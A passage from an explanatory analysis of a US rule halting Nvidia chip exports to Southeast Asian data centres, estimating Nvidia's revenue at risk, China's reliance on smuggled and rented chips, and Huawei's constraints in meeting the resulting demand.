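| $5.6bn or more | April 2024–February 2026 | Aivres's technology exports to Southeast Asia | Covers one company and includes other parts of the servers |
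| $4.6bn or more | 2023–November 2025 | Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia chips | Covers one buyer, and some servers may have come from Aivres |
| $2.5bn or more | Not stated | Servers that OBON reportedly received | Covers one buyer in Thailand |
| $7.5bn or more | Several years | Shipments that Alice Huang allegedly helped arrange | Concerns chips sent into China |

The alleged $7.5 billion equals about 6.5% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter, but the shipments spanned several years. If they were spread over the three financial years to January 2026, they made up less than 2% of Nvidia's revenue of about $407 billion over that period. Nvidia could lose all such business and still grow quickly.

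The figures for Aivres, Megaspeed and OBON add up to $12.7 billion if none of them overlap, or about 3% of revenue over the same three years. Applying that share to the latest quarter's sales gives a rough estimate of $3.6 billion a quarter in sales now at risk. The true figure could be lower, because Aivres may have sold to Megaspeed and the totals include parts that Nvidia does not make. It could also be higher, because the region has many other buyers.

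### How much the halt could reduce sales

Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion, plus or minus $3.9 billion, for the quarter to 31 January assumes no data centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia could therefore fall below the forecast by losing sales in Malaysia or Singapore, but not by losing sales in China.

Suppose Nvidia was on course for exactly $130 billion when the rule took effect, with about 75% of the quarter left. To miss the bottom of its range, it would have to lose $3.9 billion in that time. That would require exposed sales of about $5.2 billion over the full quarter, more than the rough estimate of $3.6 billion. Nvidia would also have to lose every exposed sale for the rest of the quarter without finding another buyer.

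Such a loss is unlikely while chips are scarce, because Nvidia's partners can offer the servers to buyers elsewhere. They may have to change the configuration or the delivery date, so some revenue could slip from January into February. The cost would grow if the halt continued after supply caught up with demand.

Nvidia also published its forecast on 17 November, two days after BIS released the rule, so its managers presumably knew what was coming and could have allowed for it. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, repeated the growth forecast for the following year on 1 December, five days after the Financial Times reported the halt. If she expected licences to cost Nvidia a large part of its sales, she could have said so then.

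Second Order by TKN reported that Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October. That was about 2% of data centre revenue. The forecast for the next quarter assumes none, which explains part of the slowdown it implies. Nvidia's total weekly sales would grow by about 4%, or by 6.5% if the $2.4 billion is excluded from the earlier quarter.

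China could also help Nvidia beat its forecast if officials keep approving H200 sales and Chinese companies keep buying, because its forecast doesn't include that revenue. The new rule may encourage these sales, because a Chinese company that can no longer rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia has more reason to want H200s at home.

It is harder to estimate the most that the re-examination of shipments in Taiwan could cost Nvidia. Its notice to the SEC lists fines and penalties among the possible consequences. Most of the $30.3 billion from Taiwanese customers must be ordinary business with companies such as Quanta, so far less than that total could plausibly be in question. But a problem at even one large server maker could involve more money than the halted shipments.

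### How much China depends on chips abroad

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If that is right, the November rule is a much bigger threat to Chinese AI developers than to Nvidia, which gets a few per cent of its sales from those chips.

Grunewald also estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China since Washington allowed the sales in December 2025. That now looks low, because Nvidia's $2.4 billion of shipments in a single quarter would be about 70,000 chips at the $34,000 average implied by Megaspeed's imports. However, he published his estimate six days before Nvidia's results, and some of the chips may not have reached their buyers by then. Even 70,000 is only about half the number that Megaspeed alone imported, so legal sales have not replaced the capacity abroad.

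In the article by Ortutay and Huamani on 13 November, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute predicted that Chinese AI companies would hurry to secure more of that capacity before the US tightened its controls. BIS released its rule two days later, which left very little time for a rush. Even if a company signed a large contract that week, its data centre would need to obtain a licence by February.

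Chinese developers can still rent small amounts of computing power. A company could use 700 H100s in each of ten separate data centres without any one site crossing the threshold. This could work quite well for inference, but not for training a large model. If the company linked the ten sites to train together, BIS would count them as one.

Others may turn to chips that are already in China illegally. According to financing documents that Grunewald cites, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers in China. The servers belong to a drone distributor, and the seller was part of an online liquor business. Moonshot disputes the documents. If legal renting becomes harder, smuggled chips will be worth more, giving companies like these a stronger incentive to supply them.

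### The rally in Chinese chip shares and Huawei's prospects

Lee said Chinese chipmakers' shares had "already rallied on Nvidia's troubles" by the day after the resignation. She did not name the companies or give the size of the gains, so it is hard to judge how much of the rally came from the scandal, especially as chip shares elsewhere had swung sharply that month.

The rally can't have included Huawei, China's most important designer of AI accelerators, because its employees own the company and its shares do not trade on any exchange. Investors betting on Chinese accelerators have to buy shares in smaller companies such as Cambricon, Moore Threads and MetaX, all listed in Shanghai. Those companies' share prices are at best an indirect guide to Huawei's business.

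Ortutay and Huamani suggested that stronger export controls could benefit Huawei. A Chinese AI developer that can neither buy Nvidia's best chips nor rent them abroad has to use something else, and the controls that keep out Nvidia also keep out AMD. Huawei can win that developer's order without a better accelerator than Nvidia's, as long as its own is good enough and available.

Huawei's advanced chips are hard to get. TSMC does not make advanced chips for Huawei, so Huawei depends mainly on the Chinese foundry SMIC. SMIC can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print the finest patterns, because the Netherlands does not allow their maker, ASML, to sell them to China. Instead, SMIC uses older machines and exposes parts of each wafer several times to get a similar result.

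Extra exposures take more machine time and create more chances for a defect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wafer has room for 60 accelerator chips. A factory where 80% of them work gets 48 working chips from each wafer, while one where 40% work gets 24. The second factory would need twice as many wafers to fill the same order, and each wafer would also take longer to make.

Memory is a second constraint. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate high-bandwidth memory, and the US has restricted exports of it to China since December 2024. Chinese companies are developing their own, but they started years behind.

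The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories. Foundries already had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted AI chip unless they had grounds not to. The rule gives designers in countries subject to the licence requirement, including China, fewer ways to overcome that presumption. This matters because in 2024 silicon that TSMC had made for another customer turned up in a Huawei accelerator.

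Huawei therefore can't quickly turn the demand into sales, so in the short run the extra orders would mostly lengthen its waiting list or let it charge more. They could matter more after a few years, because steady demand gives Huawei, SMIC and China's memory makers a reason to build new factories. The Straits Times called China's AI chip crunch "far from over" in a headline after Jensen Huang's return.

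Software adds to the problem. Lee pointed out that China's AI developers "depend heavily on Nvidia's ecosystem". Moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and testing programs tuned for CUDA, much as a move to AMD would, and this can take engineers months that they would otherwise spend improving their models. She thought the scandal "could be both an opportunity and a headache for China". It would mostly benefit Huawei and the listed chipmakers, and cause trouble for Alibaba, Moonshot and other AI developers until those chipmakers can supply enough chips.
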